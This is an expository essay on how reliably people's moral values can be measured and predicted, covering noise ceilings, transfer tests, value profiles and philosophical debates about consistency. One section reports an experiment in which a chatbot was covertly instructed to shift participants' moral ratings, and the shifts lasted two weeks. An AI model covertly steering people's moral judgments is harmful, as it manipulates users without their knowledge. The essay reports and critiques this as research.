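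Instability also makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on some of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. They also trained GPT-2, an old language model, on everybody's answers together. The difference was then 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors in every group.

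Some of the extra error was unavoidable, because even a model that has learned a person's usual choice can't predict when they will depart from it. But for people who were unstable on both measures, errors also increased with the number of questions since training. The increase was significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. A constant amount of noise wouldn't cause this increase, so either these people's priorities changed within about a week or they answered less carefully as the sessions went on.

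### Calculating the noise ceiling

To find the noise ceiling, the limit on agreement in any test of transfer, assume that everyone has a usual choice in each scenario and that each answer departs from it with probability f. Two answers to the same question agree if both follow the usual choice or both depart from it:

P(agree) = (1 − f)² + f² = 1 − 2f(1 − f)

For the controversial pairs in Study Two, f was about 0.14, which gives

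1 − 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.76

The same limit applies when comparing answers to two different scenarios. Even if a value carries over perfectly, so that everybody's usual choice in one scenario matches their usual choice in the other, only about 76% of the answers will match.

Now suppose that researchers observe 70% agreement across scenarios. Random answers would agree 50% of the time, so the share of the attainable agreement above chance is

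(70 − 50) ÷ (76 − 50) ≈ 77%

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how many usual choices match. If q is the share of people whose usual choices match, their answers agree 76% of the time, while everyone else's agree 24% of the time. Therefore

0.76q + 0.24(1 − q) = 0.70

and q is about 0.88. A reader who took the raw figure at face value would think that the value had failed to carry over for 30% of people, when the corrected estimate is 12%.

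It is easy to confuse f with the share of people who change their answer between two occasions. Boerstler and colleagues measured departures from a usual choice, so their 14% is f, and it implies that about 24% of people would give conflicting answers on any two occasions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14% is the share of conflicting answers itself, which corresponds to an f of only about 8%. (Another 11% of their participants moved onto or away from "Neither", the middle of the scale, which has no equivalent in the kidney studies.)

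Instability also limits how strongly ratings of two dilemmas can correlate. Repeated ratings of the sacrificial dilemmas correlated at 0.66. If two dilemmas are both that reliable, their ratings will probably not correlate with each other above about 0.66, even if people's underlying views of the two are identical. An observed correlation of 0.40 would then be about 61% of the maximum.

The ceiling is higher for a model's predictions, because a model can predict each person's usual choice every time. Such a model would match 86% of single answers (1 − f). Some researchers report results relative to people's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for research on AI copies of individual people, describes how Park and colleagues built AI agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents reproduced the participants' survey answers "at 85%", meaning 85%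 as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people matched their earlier answers 80% of the time, for example, the agents would have matched 68%.

Disagreement between people also limits how accurate a model can be when it makes one prediction for everyone. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), a study of how people compare faces, estimated this limit from differences between participants. Such an estimate suits a test of transfer for a population, but a test for individuals needs repeated answers from each person.

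### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 76% assumes that everyone wavers equally often, which the kidney studies contradict. If half of the people never waver and the other half depart from their usual choice 28% of the time, the average is still 14%. But the first half always repeat their answers and the second half repeat theirs about 60% of the time, so the limit rises to 80%. Observed agreement of 70% is then 20 points above chance, only two thirds of the 30 points possible. The rates of wavering in this example have a standard deviation of 14 points, about the same as in Study Two, so 80% may be closer to the true limit if the same people waver in both scenarios.

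The calculation also uses the same f for both scenarios. If people depart from their usual choice 1% of the time in an easy scenario and 14% of the time in a hard one, the ceiling is about 85%. Researchers therefore have to repeat the scenarios they are testing, and can't use a figure from kidney patients for advice about abortion.

Chance agreement is 50% only if people choose both options equally often. If 70% choose the same option in each scenario, unrelated answers agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Observed agreement of 70% then falls to 67% of what is attainable above chance.

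Finally, a person's answers have to be independent of each other apart from the influence of that person's usual choice. Someone who recognises a question and repeats their earlier answer from memory will seem more stable than they are, which sets the ceiling too high and makes transfer look worse than it is. Two answers from the same session may also agree because the person was in the same mood for both. It is therefore best to leave the same interval between repeated questions as between the two scenarios being compared.

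Researchers can raise the ceiling by asking each question several times and using the majority answer. When f is 14% for everyone, a few repetitions raise it a lot.

| Answers per scenario | Majority departs from the usual choice | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 76% |
| 3 | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 2% | 96% |

*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) derives a similar result for recordings of brain activity, where averaging n repeats divides the variance of the noise by n. Repeating a question won't help if people are indifferent between the options, because they have no usual choice to find.

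Unstable answers make transfer look worse for individuals but better in comparisons between groups. Suppose an option is the usual choice of 60% of people in one scenario and 40% in another. If everyone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, researchers observe about 57% and 43%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 14. In the moral graph study, any random ticking would have brought the two selection rates closer together. Klingefjord and colleagues report no repeated votes, so nobody can tell by how much.

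### When the interview changes the answer

The way researchers collect answers can also change them. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested how much a chatbot can change people's moral judgments. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 rated eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again.

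Four of the conversations were about the event. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The other four conversations were about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 people rated all the events again.

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
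|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the shift was still present two weeks later. The differences between the second and third ratings were not significant, although Teng and colleagues suggest that the effect grew.

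The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which weakens the design because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time even if nobody talks to them. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this, since high and low ratings could drift in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. The experiment also lacks a condition where the chatbot discussed the event without taking a side, so part of the shift could come from spending five minutes thinking about the event.

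Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the manipulation. This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it.

The title mentions moral values, but the participants rated individual acts, so their ratings are verdicts. A lasting change may be easier to produce in a verdict on one case than in a general priority. That may explain why the result differs from *Deflecting the Value Compass*, where the shift in people's priorities had receded by the next task.

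Nobody instructed GPT-4 to change people's views in the moral graph interviews, so the size of the effect in Hong Kong is weak evidence of the size of any effect in those interviews. But the Hong Kong experiment shows why repeating the questions afterwards isn't enough. If an interview changes people's answers and the change lasts two weeks, participants who return after one week will repeat their new answers. The answers will look very stable, and the noise ceiling will be high, even though the chatbot helped produce those answers.

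To detect this, researchers would have to record people's answers before the chatbot's first message. They could assign participants at random to a chatbot, a human interviewer or a written questionnaire, and ask everyone again two weeks later without any interviewer. If the chatbot group's answers had changed more than the other groups' answers, the chatbot would be responsible for part of the change.

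They should also include a scenario that never came up in the interview. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the conversations had only weak and inconsistent effects on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts. A chatbot may therefore change someone's answer about the case they discussed without changing their answer about the next one, and a test of transfer would then count the difference as a failure of the person's values to carry over.

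## Predicting what a person will judge or do in a new situation

If a value carries over to a new situation, someone who knows the value should be able to predict what the person will say there. Researchers can test this by estimating a person's values from some scenarios and then predicting the person's answers to others that they held out. This test is stricter than a vote on values cards because a voter can decide on the spot that a value applies, while a prediction commits the researchers in advance to what the value implies and can turn out to be wrong.

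A correct prediction proves more when the held-out scenario is less like the ones the person has already judged. Suppose researchers know how someone weighs age and lawfulness when a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups. The easiest test is to predict their judgment in another dilemma of the same kind, with different people in the road. A harder test combines features the person has never judged together, such as children crossing against the light, to check whether the weights can be added as they are in the model. A new subject area is harder still, such as which patient gets a kidney, where youth may matter for other reasons or not at all. The hardest test is to predict what the person does when the choice is real.

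### What to compare an accuracy figure with

An accuracy of 76% may be excellent or nearly worthless. The table gives an invented example for questions with two options.

| Method of prediction | Held-out answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% |
| A model fitted to a different person | 71% |
| The majority's answer to each scenario | 72% |
| A model fitted to the person | 76% |
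| The person's own usual choice every time (the noise ceiling) | 86% |

Predicting that a person will agree with the majority is right 72% of the time and requires no knowledge of that person. The fitted model is right 76% of the time, so it gains 4 of the 14 points between the majority baseline and the noise ceiling of 86%, or about 29%. Without the majority figure, readers would probably compare 76% with a coin toss and greatly overestimate how much the model captures about the individual.

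The other person's model is a useful second comparison because it can make predictions even for scenarios that nobody else has answered. If it predicts the person's answers nearly as accurately as their own model does, most of the accuracy comes from values that people share.

### Thirteen dilemmas per visitor

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, predicted individual answers on the Moral Machine website. They took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 visitors and sampled groups of different sizes from these visitors. For each person sampled, they fitted their model to eight answers and predicted the other five.

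Eight answers are too few for the model's 18 features, such as being young, female or a doctor, so it uses a remedy that Noothigattu and colleagues also mention. It assumes that each person's weights, wᵢ, come from a bell-shaped distribution around the average weights of a group:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

Σ records how much people's weights differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. If people who give extra weight to infants also tend to give it to pregnant women, the model can use a person's answers about infants to help estimate the weight they give to pregnant women.

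As a simplified example, suppose a visitor spared the young in both of the dilemmas where age mattered, while her group spares them 75% of the time. An estimate from her answers alone would be 100%, which is too strong a conclusion from two dilemmas. If the group's record counts as eight answers, six of which spare the young, the combined estimate is (6 + 2) ÷ (8 + 2), or 80%.

Kim and colleagues compared this model with three simpler ones. The first gave everyone the same weight for each character, such as an elderly man. The second gave everyone the same weights for the 18 features. The third estimated each person's weights separately, without using data from the rest of the group. As the group grew from 4 people to 128, the full model became steadily more accurate, while the third simpler model didn't improve.

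The comparison with the second model matters most for transfer. That model uses shared weights, which makes it a baseline much like the majority answer, so any advantage over it comes from knowing something about the individual. An advantage over the third model shows only that other people's answers help to predict the individual's. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing them and report no noise ceiling, so it is hard to say how much of the possible improvement their model achieved.

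The website combined its characters at random, so many of the five held-out dilemmas would have contained combinations that the visitor hadn't judged, but nobody deliberately held out a particular combination. A stricter test would exclude every dilemma in which children cross against the light from the first eight answers, then test the model only on dilemmas of that kind. In such a test, a fixed-weight model would make wrong predictions about the person in the kidney interviews who cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many.

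Kim and colleagues also found that, among 1,727 American visitors, answers were slower in dilemmas where the model's prediction was less certain. This fits the kidney studies, in which people wavered most over closely matched patients. It also means that researchers can raise or lower an accuracy figure by changing the number of closely balanced dilemmas, which is another reason to report the majority's score on the same dilemmas.

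### Do people recognise their own values?

Everyday dilemmas have no ready-made list of features. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used software that represents each possible action as 4,096 numbers, far too many to estimate a weight for each from 20 choices. They had a language model suggest reasons for choosing one action over another, then condense them into ten dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. A person's profile is ten weights, one per dimension.

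In one experiment, 450 people each chose the "more ethical or understandable" action in 20 dilemmas. In another, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. The researchers predicted each choice from that person's other 19 choices.

Among participants who only made choices, the ten named dimensions outperformed ten random directions through the same numbers by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. This shows that the dimensions summarize the content of the options well, but random directions are a weak baseline. If most people prefer the honest action, a model with the average participant's weights might do just as well. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't compare their profiles with the majority answer or with another participant's profile, so their result is little evidence of how much individuals differ.

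After each choice, the other participants also saw statements the model had inferred about them, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could confirm or remove each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. At the end, participants compared a profile that used their corrections with one that did not.

The table shows how much the corrections improved accuracy, first with settings the researchers tuned afterwards on other participants, and then with the settings that produced the profiles people saw. In the last column, positive numbers mean people preferred the corrected profile.

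| | Gain in accuracy, tuned settings | Gain in accuracy, settings used live | Preference for the corrected profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +4.5 points | +1.8 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change strength | +2.3 points | +1.1 points (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films, confirm or remove | −0.7 points (not significant) | +0.1 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, change strength | +2.6 points | +0.5 points (not significant) | +1.37 |

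People liked the corrected profiles most in the film experiment, where correcting the profiles they saw had hardly improved accuracy. One likely reason is that they recognised what they had just told the software. A person's approval of a description of their values is weak evidence that it predicts anything. Participants in the moral graph study also approved their values cards, but nobody used the cards to predict their judgments.

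Still, the corrections helped on dilemmas, mostly when the model had seen few choices. People seem to know something about their moral priorities that a handful of their choices doesn't reveal.

The same researchers also simulated 50 people whose weights never changed, so that their values carried over perfectly, but who sometimes chose at random against those weights. The model was fitted to 20 dilemma choices from each person and correctly predicted 58.7% of held-out choices. The errors came from the randomness and from having so few answers to learn from. An accuracy of 59% for real people would therefore be compatible with perfect transfer, and only repeated questions and longer sessions could show whether that was the right explanation.

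### Value profiles in ordinary language

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights with a written description. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short text about the values that might explain those ratings. A second model reads only the profile and predicts the person's other ratings. The researchers trained this second model on half of the people and tested it on the other half.

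The text does affect the predictions in sensible ways. Asked whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, the model gave "immoral" a probability of 94% when the profile put the collective good above individual needs, and "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile was about individual liberty.

Sorensen and colleagues measured success by the probability that the model gave to the answer the person actually chose. They took the logarithm of this probability and calculated how much it rose, on average, when the model had information about the person:

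usable information = average log p(actual answer, with the information) − average log p(actual answer, without it)

On the four large datasets, profiles written by the strongest model kept over 70% of the usable information in the ratings they summarised. This is a share of the predictive gain from the ratings, not an accuracy rate. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% with no information about the person, 75% with their earlier ratings, and 70% with only the profile. The gains are log(0.75/0.60) = 0.223 and log(0.70/0.60) = 0.154, so the profile keeps 69% of the information. If the ratings had raised the probability only to 62% and the profile to 61.4%, the share would be about the same, although neither would be of much practical use.

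The improvement over the no-information model was statistically significant on all four datasets. That model learns how people in general answer each kind of question, so it is a fair baseline, similar to predicting the majority answer. Demographic details such as age and religion helped little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. Sorensen and colleagues mention in a footnote that people's inconsistency limits individual prediction, but they don't estimate the limit.

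Of the four large datasets, only ValuePrism consists of moral judgments. The other three contain political opinions, ratings of hate speech and ratings of toxic chatbot conversations. Each "rater" in ValuePrism is a value, right or duty with judgments attached to it, not a person. Predicting the rest of a rater's judgments from some of them shows that a language model can work out what a value implies, but it can't show that any person applies the value consistently.

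Even there, some of the success may come from people's general tendency to give high or low ratings. For toxic conversations, sorting people into just two groups kept 60% of the usable information. One group's profile described a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other's described a strong reaction to it. A person who calls most conversations toxic will probably call the next one toxic too. This tendency may reflect a moral value or only a habit of using one end of the scale. Control conversations that nearly everybody considers harmless would help to separate the two explanations.

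Sorensen and colleagues also point out that several values can explain the same ratings, and that the model writing the profile may pick one arbitrarily. For example, the wish not to steer the woman considering an abortion had two possible explanations, which predicted different judgments only in the homework scenario. Accuracy on more cases of the same kind therefore doesn't prove that a profile names the right value.

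Value profiles also did little to help predict the reasons people gave. One small dataset included explanations that 259 people in Britain wrote for their opinions. Earlier examples of a person's writing helped a model predict the wording of new explanations, but value profiles did not significantly improve its predictions. This may be because the dataset was too small, or because wording depends on style as well as values.

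### From a game to a questionnaire

De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, tried to learn people's values from what they did in a game. Ten players, in two groups, played themselves in a story about a fake prize draw. They decided, for example, whether to open a suspicious link and whether to help an elderly concierge set up an email account. They kept diaries and afterwards compared the game with their own lives. ChatGPT used these records to describe how each player approached digital privacy.

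A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café for a discount. ChatGPT predicted 81% of the answers correctly when it had the records, an overview of the game and instructions to reason like an anthropologist. It got 68% without the anthropological material and 51% with the records alone.

The 81% comes from 100 answers, so the margin of error would be about 8 points even if they were all independent. The bigger problem is that the 81% isn't compared with the score from always giving the majority answer. In all ten questions, "no" is the cautious reply, such as not scanning the code, not opening the attachment or not giving an unknown shop your credit card number. If the players said no eight times out of ten, a program that always answered "no" would score 80% without using any information about them. The overview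 may also have encouraged "no" answers, because it listed the risks of each scene, including phishing and identity theft. That could account for part of the jump from 51% to 68%, though only the full set of answers could show whether it did.

The game may also have made the players more alike. While playing, one realised that she had underestimated the dangers of public Wi-Fi. If others became more careful for the same reason, the game would have produced some of the values it was supposed to reveal, and these players' later answers would be easier to predict.

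One player's answers show that people's descriptions of themselves can mislead. He had worked in law enforcement and presented himself as an expert, but said he would scan the café's code without checking where it came from. The two better-informed versions of ChatGPT each predicted only six of his ten answers correctly. His answer about the code was hypothetical, so the study doesn't show what he would do outside a real café.

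De Ninno and colleagues wrote the questions with the help of ChatGPT, which used the original game scenes as a guide. The questionnaire therefore differs from the game in format and details but stays close to its subject.

### A new subject area

Predicting someone's judgments about parenting from their choices about privacy would be much harder. None of the studies above did anything similar, and Wojtowicz and colleagues say they did not study this kind of transfer.

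Computer scientists test whether software trained to recognise moral values in texts on one topic can recognise them in texts on another. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) calls this cross-domain prediction, as opposed to within-domain prediction, where the training and test texts share a topic. In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on some of seven collections of social media posts and tested it on others. They found that it could recognise values in a new topic, but that further training on that topic could make it forget what it had learned. These results concern how people express values in writing, so software that recognises appeals to fairness in any topic might still be unable to predict whether a person who appeals to fairness once will do so again.

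In *Axies*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) argue that general values such as Schwartz's are too abstract to explain decisions in a particular context. Their method builds a separate list of values for each subject. Software selects varied examples from a large collection of written opinions, and annotators name the values behind them. Six annotators produced lists for two subjects, Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy. Two policy experts and 52 online workers then evaluated the lists, which were specific to their contexts and fairly consistent between annotators. The study tested whether the values suited the subject. It did not try to predict any individual's choices, so it has no accuracy figure.

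If Liscio and colleagues are right, the values most likely to apply to a new subject may be the least informative about it. "Distrusts official-looking messages" should predict quite well whether someone opens a suspicious email, but it doesn't apply to homework. "Values security" applies to both, but it gives little indication of whether a worried parent should lock up the computer. A good test would therefore report how often a profile's predictions are correct in the new subject and how much they improve on always predicting the majority answer.

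### From answers to acts

The best-known evidence on whether people behave consistently comes from *Studies in Deceit* (1928), in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave roughly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal with no apparent risk of being caught. In some tests, children marked their own papers with an answer key, not knowing that the researchers had already recorded their original answers. In others, they reported their own results in athletic contests.

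The correlation between one kind of test and another averaged about 0.23, which is weak. If researchers divided the children into a more honest half and a less honest half on each of two tests, and the scores followed bell curves, about 57% of the children would land in the same half both times, compared with 50% by chance. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depends largely on the situation and is not a single trait.

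Sceptics about personality later relied on these results. The psychologist Seymour Epstein answered the sceptics in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), arguing that a single act is a poor measurement, like a single exam question. Correlations between people's behaviour on one day and another were usually low, but they were much higher when he averaged behaviour over many days.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected size of this effect. If single tests correlate at r, the average of n tests should correlate with the average of n other tests at

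n·r ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r = 0.23, this gives 0.47 for three tests, 0.73 for nine and 0.88 for twenty-five. Honesty looks like a fairly stable trait if researchers measure it with enough tests.

Epstein's argument doesn't make single acts predictable, though. The average of nine tests should correlate with one further test at only about 0.41, and even an unlimited number of tests would get no higher than √0.23, or about 0.48. Both sides can therefore be right, since past behaviour can show which pupils cheat more often over the year, but predictions of whether a certain pupil will copy tomorrow will often be wrong.

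Hartshorne and May correlated children's conduct on one test with their conduct on another, but their results also imply a limit on how well stated values can predict conduct. Even if children described their general level of honesty perfectly, their descriptions would correlate with a single test at no more than about 0.48. A low correlation between what people say and one thing they do is therefore not enough to show hypocrisy.

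Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested a single act in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In the laboratory, they then faced a cage of five mice and a cage with one. They believed the five mice were about to get a painful shock unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock. Participants' answers to the dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of what they felt and thought about the decision.

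A separate group only imagined the choice about the mice. About 66% of them said they would press the button, compared with 84% of those who believed the shock was real. The hypothetical version therefore correctly predicted what most people would do, but those who only imagined the choice were about twice as likely to refuse.

The comparison that followed the same individuals also changed the subject, from killing people to hurting mice. If their answers failed to predict their behavior, the reason could be that the answers didn't carry over to conduct or that they didn't carry over to mice. The other comparison kept the subject the same but used different people, so it could only compare averages. To isolate the step from words to conduct, researchers would need to ask the same people about the mice beforehand, but participants might then act to match what they had said. The experiment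 also left little to predict, because 84% of participants pressed the button.

Stated choices predicted real behavior much better in *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior* by Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015). Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual foreigners' citizenship applications, and voters received leaflets describing each applicant. The researchers later asked Swiss citizens to judge imaginary applicants described by the same characteristics, such as country of origin, and compared how much each characteristic mattered in the survey and in the referendums. When respondents saw two applicants side by side, the survey's estimates were within about 2 percentage points of the real effects on average.

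The survey probably succeeded mainly because it was so similar to the vote. In both cases, people read a short description of a stranger and gave an opinion. Voters acted in private, gave up almost nothing, and could each assume that their own vote would rarely decide the result. People in the mouse experiment, by contrast, had to press a button with the cages in front of them, after answering questions about something else. This explanation fits the study by FeldmanHall and colleagues, where more context brought hypothetical answers closer to real behaviour.

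The Swiss study also used an easier test of prediction. It compared the effects of applicants' characteristics, which can match even if overall support doesn't. Suppose survey respondents accept 60% of applicants from one country and 50% from another, while real voters accept 45% and 35%. The survey overstates support for both groups by 15 points but still gives the correct 10-point effect of nationality.

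Finally, it averaged over thousands of decisions, as Epstein recommended, and did not follow individuals from the survey to the vote. The results support using a survey to forecast what a population will favour in a vote that closely resembles its questions. They don't show whether a respondent who accepted a Turkish applicant in the survey would have voted for one in the referendum.

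## When a changed answer is a mistake and when it is right

Someone may have a good reason to leave the decision to the woman considering an abortion but not to the ten-year-old avoiding his homework. The tests described so far would treat this changed answer as a failure of transfer, once researchers have allowed for noise. Calling it a failure requires a view on whether the value ought to carry over, and philosophers disagree about this.

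### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters morally by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. In an example by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans the same thing, but finds that the child has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Jones seems as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

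Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to generalizing from one pair of cases to all of them. If a doctor has enough of a drug to save either five patients or one who needs the whole supply, most people would approve of her treating the five and letting the one die. Most people would be appalled if she killed a patient so that his organs could save five others. The table gives invented scores for how wrong each act is, from 0 to 10.

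| Reason for acting | Letting one person die | Killing one person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get an inheritance | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| To save five patients | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Rachels' conclusion follows only if wrongness is a sum to which killing always contributes the same amount. *The Significance of Value Additivity* defines value as additive when the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. It mentions a knife and fork, which are far more useful together than either is alone. No fixed amount for killing fits both rows of the table, so the answer in one row doesn't determine the answer in the other. This doesn't prove that killing is worse than letting die, and it would be equally wrong to conclude from the doctor's case that Smith must be worse than Jones.

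The weighted sums that researchers fit to forced choices are additive too, unless they include interactions. A feature's weight may therefore differ between two sets of scenarios because an additive model is wrong, even if the people choosing are consistent.

The way researchers measure can also make additive values look non-additive. On a scale that stops at 10, nobody who gives Jones a 10 can rate Smith any worse. Percentages have a similar problem near 100%. In a Bradley–Terry model, a feature with a weight of 0.85 raises the chance of choosing an option from 50% to 70%, but from 90% to only about 95%. The feature has the same weight in both cases, but its effect looks about four times as large in the first.

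### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He argues for holism about reasons, the view that a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with a funny remark. If the listeners will appreciate the remark, its humour is a reason to make it. If it would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one. If it mocks someone at a funeral, its humour counts against making it, because the funnier it is, the more it will hurt.

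Holists call the receptive audience an enabler because it allows the humour to count, and they call the offensiveness a defeater. An overly sombre mood can be an intensifier, which makes the humour count for more. In the homework scenario, being able to understand the consequences might be an enabler for the value of letting people decide. Someone who thinks a ten-year-old lacks that ability could leave the card unticked without caring any less about self-determination.

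Under holism, a fact can count differently in different cases, but some facts may still count the same way in every case anyone meets. In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002), Cullity defends a weaker view, that some considerations can count for an act in one case and against an act in another, while others always count the same way. For example, causing an animal to suffer seems always to count against an act. If Cullity is right, researchers should expect some values to transfer much better than others, and an average over all of them would hide this difference.

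### The case for consistency

R. M. Hare, whom Dancy set out to oppose, held that anyone who calls an act wrong must say the same of any other act that is similar in every relevant respect. Dancy took this to imply that a reason in one case is a reason in every case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reading of Hare is open to objection.

If a changed answer requires only some difference between the two scenarios, the requirement is easy to satisfy, because any two real scenarios differ somehow. It becomes demanding once people have to name the difference. Someone who says that ten is too young to decide about homework should say the same about other decisions of similar difficulty. If they would let a ten-year-old choose which divorced parent to live with, they need to find a further difference or give up one of the answers.

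Brad Hooker defends principles by describing reasons more fully. On his view, what the holist calls a reason, an enabler and the absence of a defeater are all parts of one larger reason. The reason to make the remark is that it is funny, inoffensive and welcome, and that combination always counts in favour of making it. But such a detailed reason may seldom recur, so a values card that listed every condition might apply safely to only a few situations.

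Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept for the sake of argument that reasons vary, but deny that this leaves morality without principles, because principles may determine how reasons vary. On their reading of Kant, for example, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only when the happiness and the means of getting it are morally permissible. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what moral properties are, which holism doesn't settle.

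They also argue that people could not judge new situations correctly, as they can, unless a limited number of facts could serve as reasons and a limited number of enablers and defeaters affected those reasons in regular ways. In *A Matter of Principle* (2007), a review of their book and Dancy's, Mark Schroeder objects that they assume too much about how far moral wisdom extends. A wise person's judgment might fail in a situation unlike any before. This dispute matters to developers of AI systems because they want values that hold in such situations.

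### What each view predicts

These are theories about which reasons people really have, so they predict survey answers only if people judge reasonably well.

| View | Expected result of a transfer test | What counts as inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Additive weights | A feature has the same weight in every scenario | Any change in weight beyond noise |
| Complete reasons (Hooker) | A fully described reason keeps its direction wherever it applies | Accepting the complete reason in one case and rejecting it in another |
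| Regular exceptions (McKeever and Ridge) | Weights change, but a limited set of conditions predicts how | A change when none of those conditions has changed |
| Holism without principles (Dancy) | Weights and directions change in ways that no list need capture | Different verdicts with no relevant difference between the cases |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart with data. An additive model of ten yes-or-no features needs ten weights, but 45 pairs of features could interact, and there are 1,024 possible combinations in all. If a model with a few exceptions fails to predict new verdicts, Dancy may be right, or the researchers may have missed the right exceptions. If the model predicts verdicts well across thousands of varied scenarios, his view becomes less useful as a description of how people judge, though it could still be true of some other case.

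On all four views, it is a mistake to give different verdicts on two descriptions that differ in nothing that matters morally. Researchers can therefore look for these mistakes without first deciding which view of principles is right.

### Changing what should not matter

The order of the questions is probably irrelevant to the right answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that it affected philosophers' moral verdicts about as much as other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the test with 497 new participants who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. They also added several conditions that might have protected the philosophers from the effect of order.

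All participants judged a case where someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. They also judged a case where someone saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path, or by dropping him into it through a trapdoor. They rated each case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

People rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. This 1-point shift, from order alone, was more than half the average difference of 1.6 points between pushing the man and flipping the switch. When the switch came first, 24% of people rated the two actions as equally bad, compared with 45% when it came second.

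Wording had a large effect too. In one scenario, a disease was about to kill 800 people, and participants chose between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving everyone. The numbers were the same in both versions, but one described how many people would be saved and the other how many would die. A similar scenario involved a nuclear accident. In the first scenario they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned people being saved, compared with 79% when the options mentioned people dying.

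Half of the participants were told to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This group took roughly twice as long over the boxcar cases, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later work has confirmed the earlier findings on philosophers.

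Some of these changes might be reasonable. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the wording affected answers less in the second scenario than in the first, and experts should know that the numbers are meant to be exact. But they accept that the answers could be rational for some other reason.

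People might also learn something from the first case. Judging the push could remind them that flipping the switch kills someone too. If so, their views after seeing both cases should be similar, whatever the order. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) checked this by asking participants at the end about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had seen the switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push first. When two pairs of cases both favoured the same answer, the figures were 70% and 28%.

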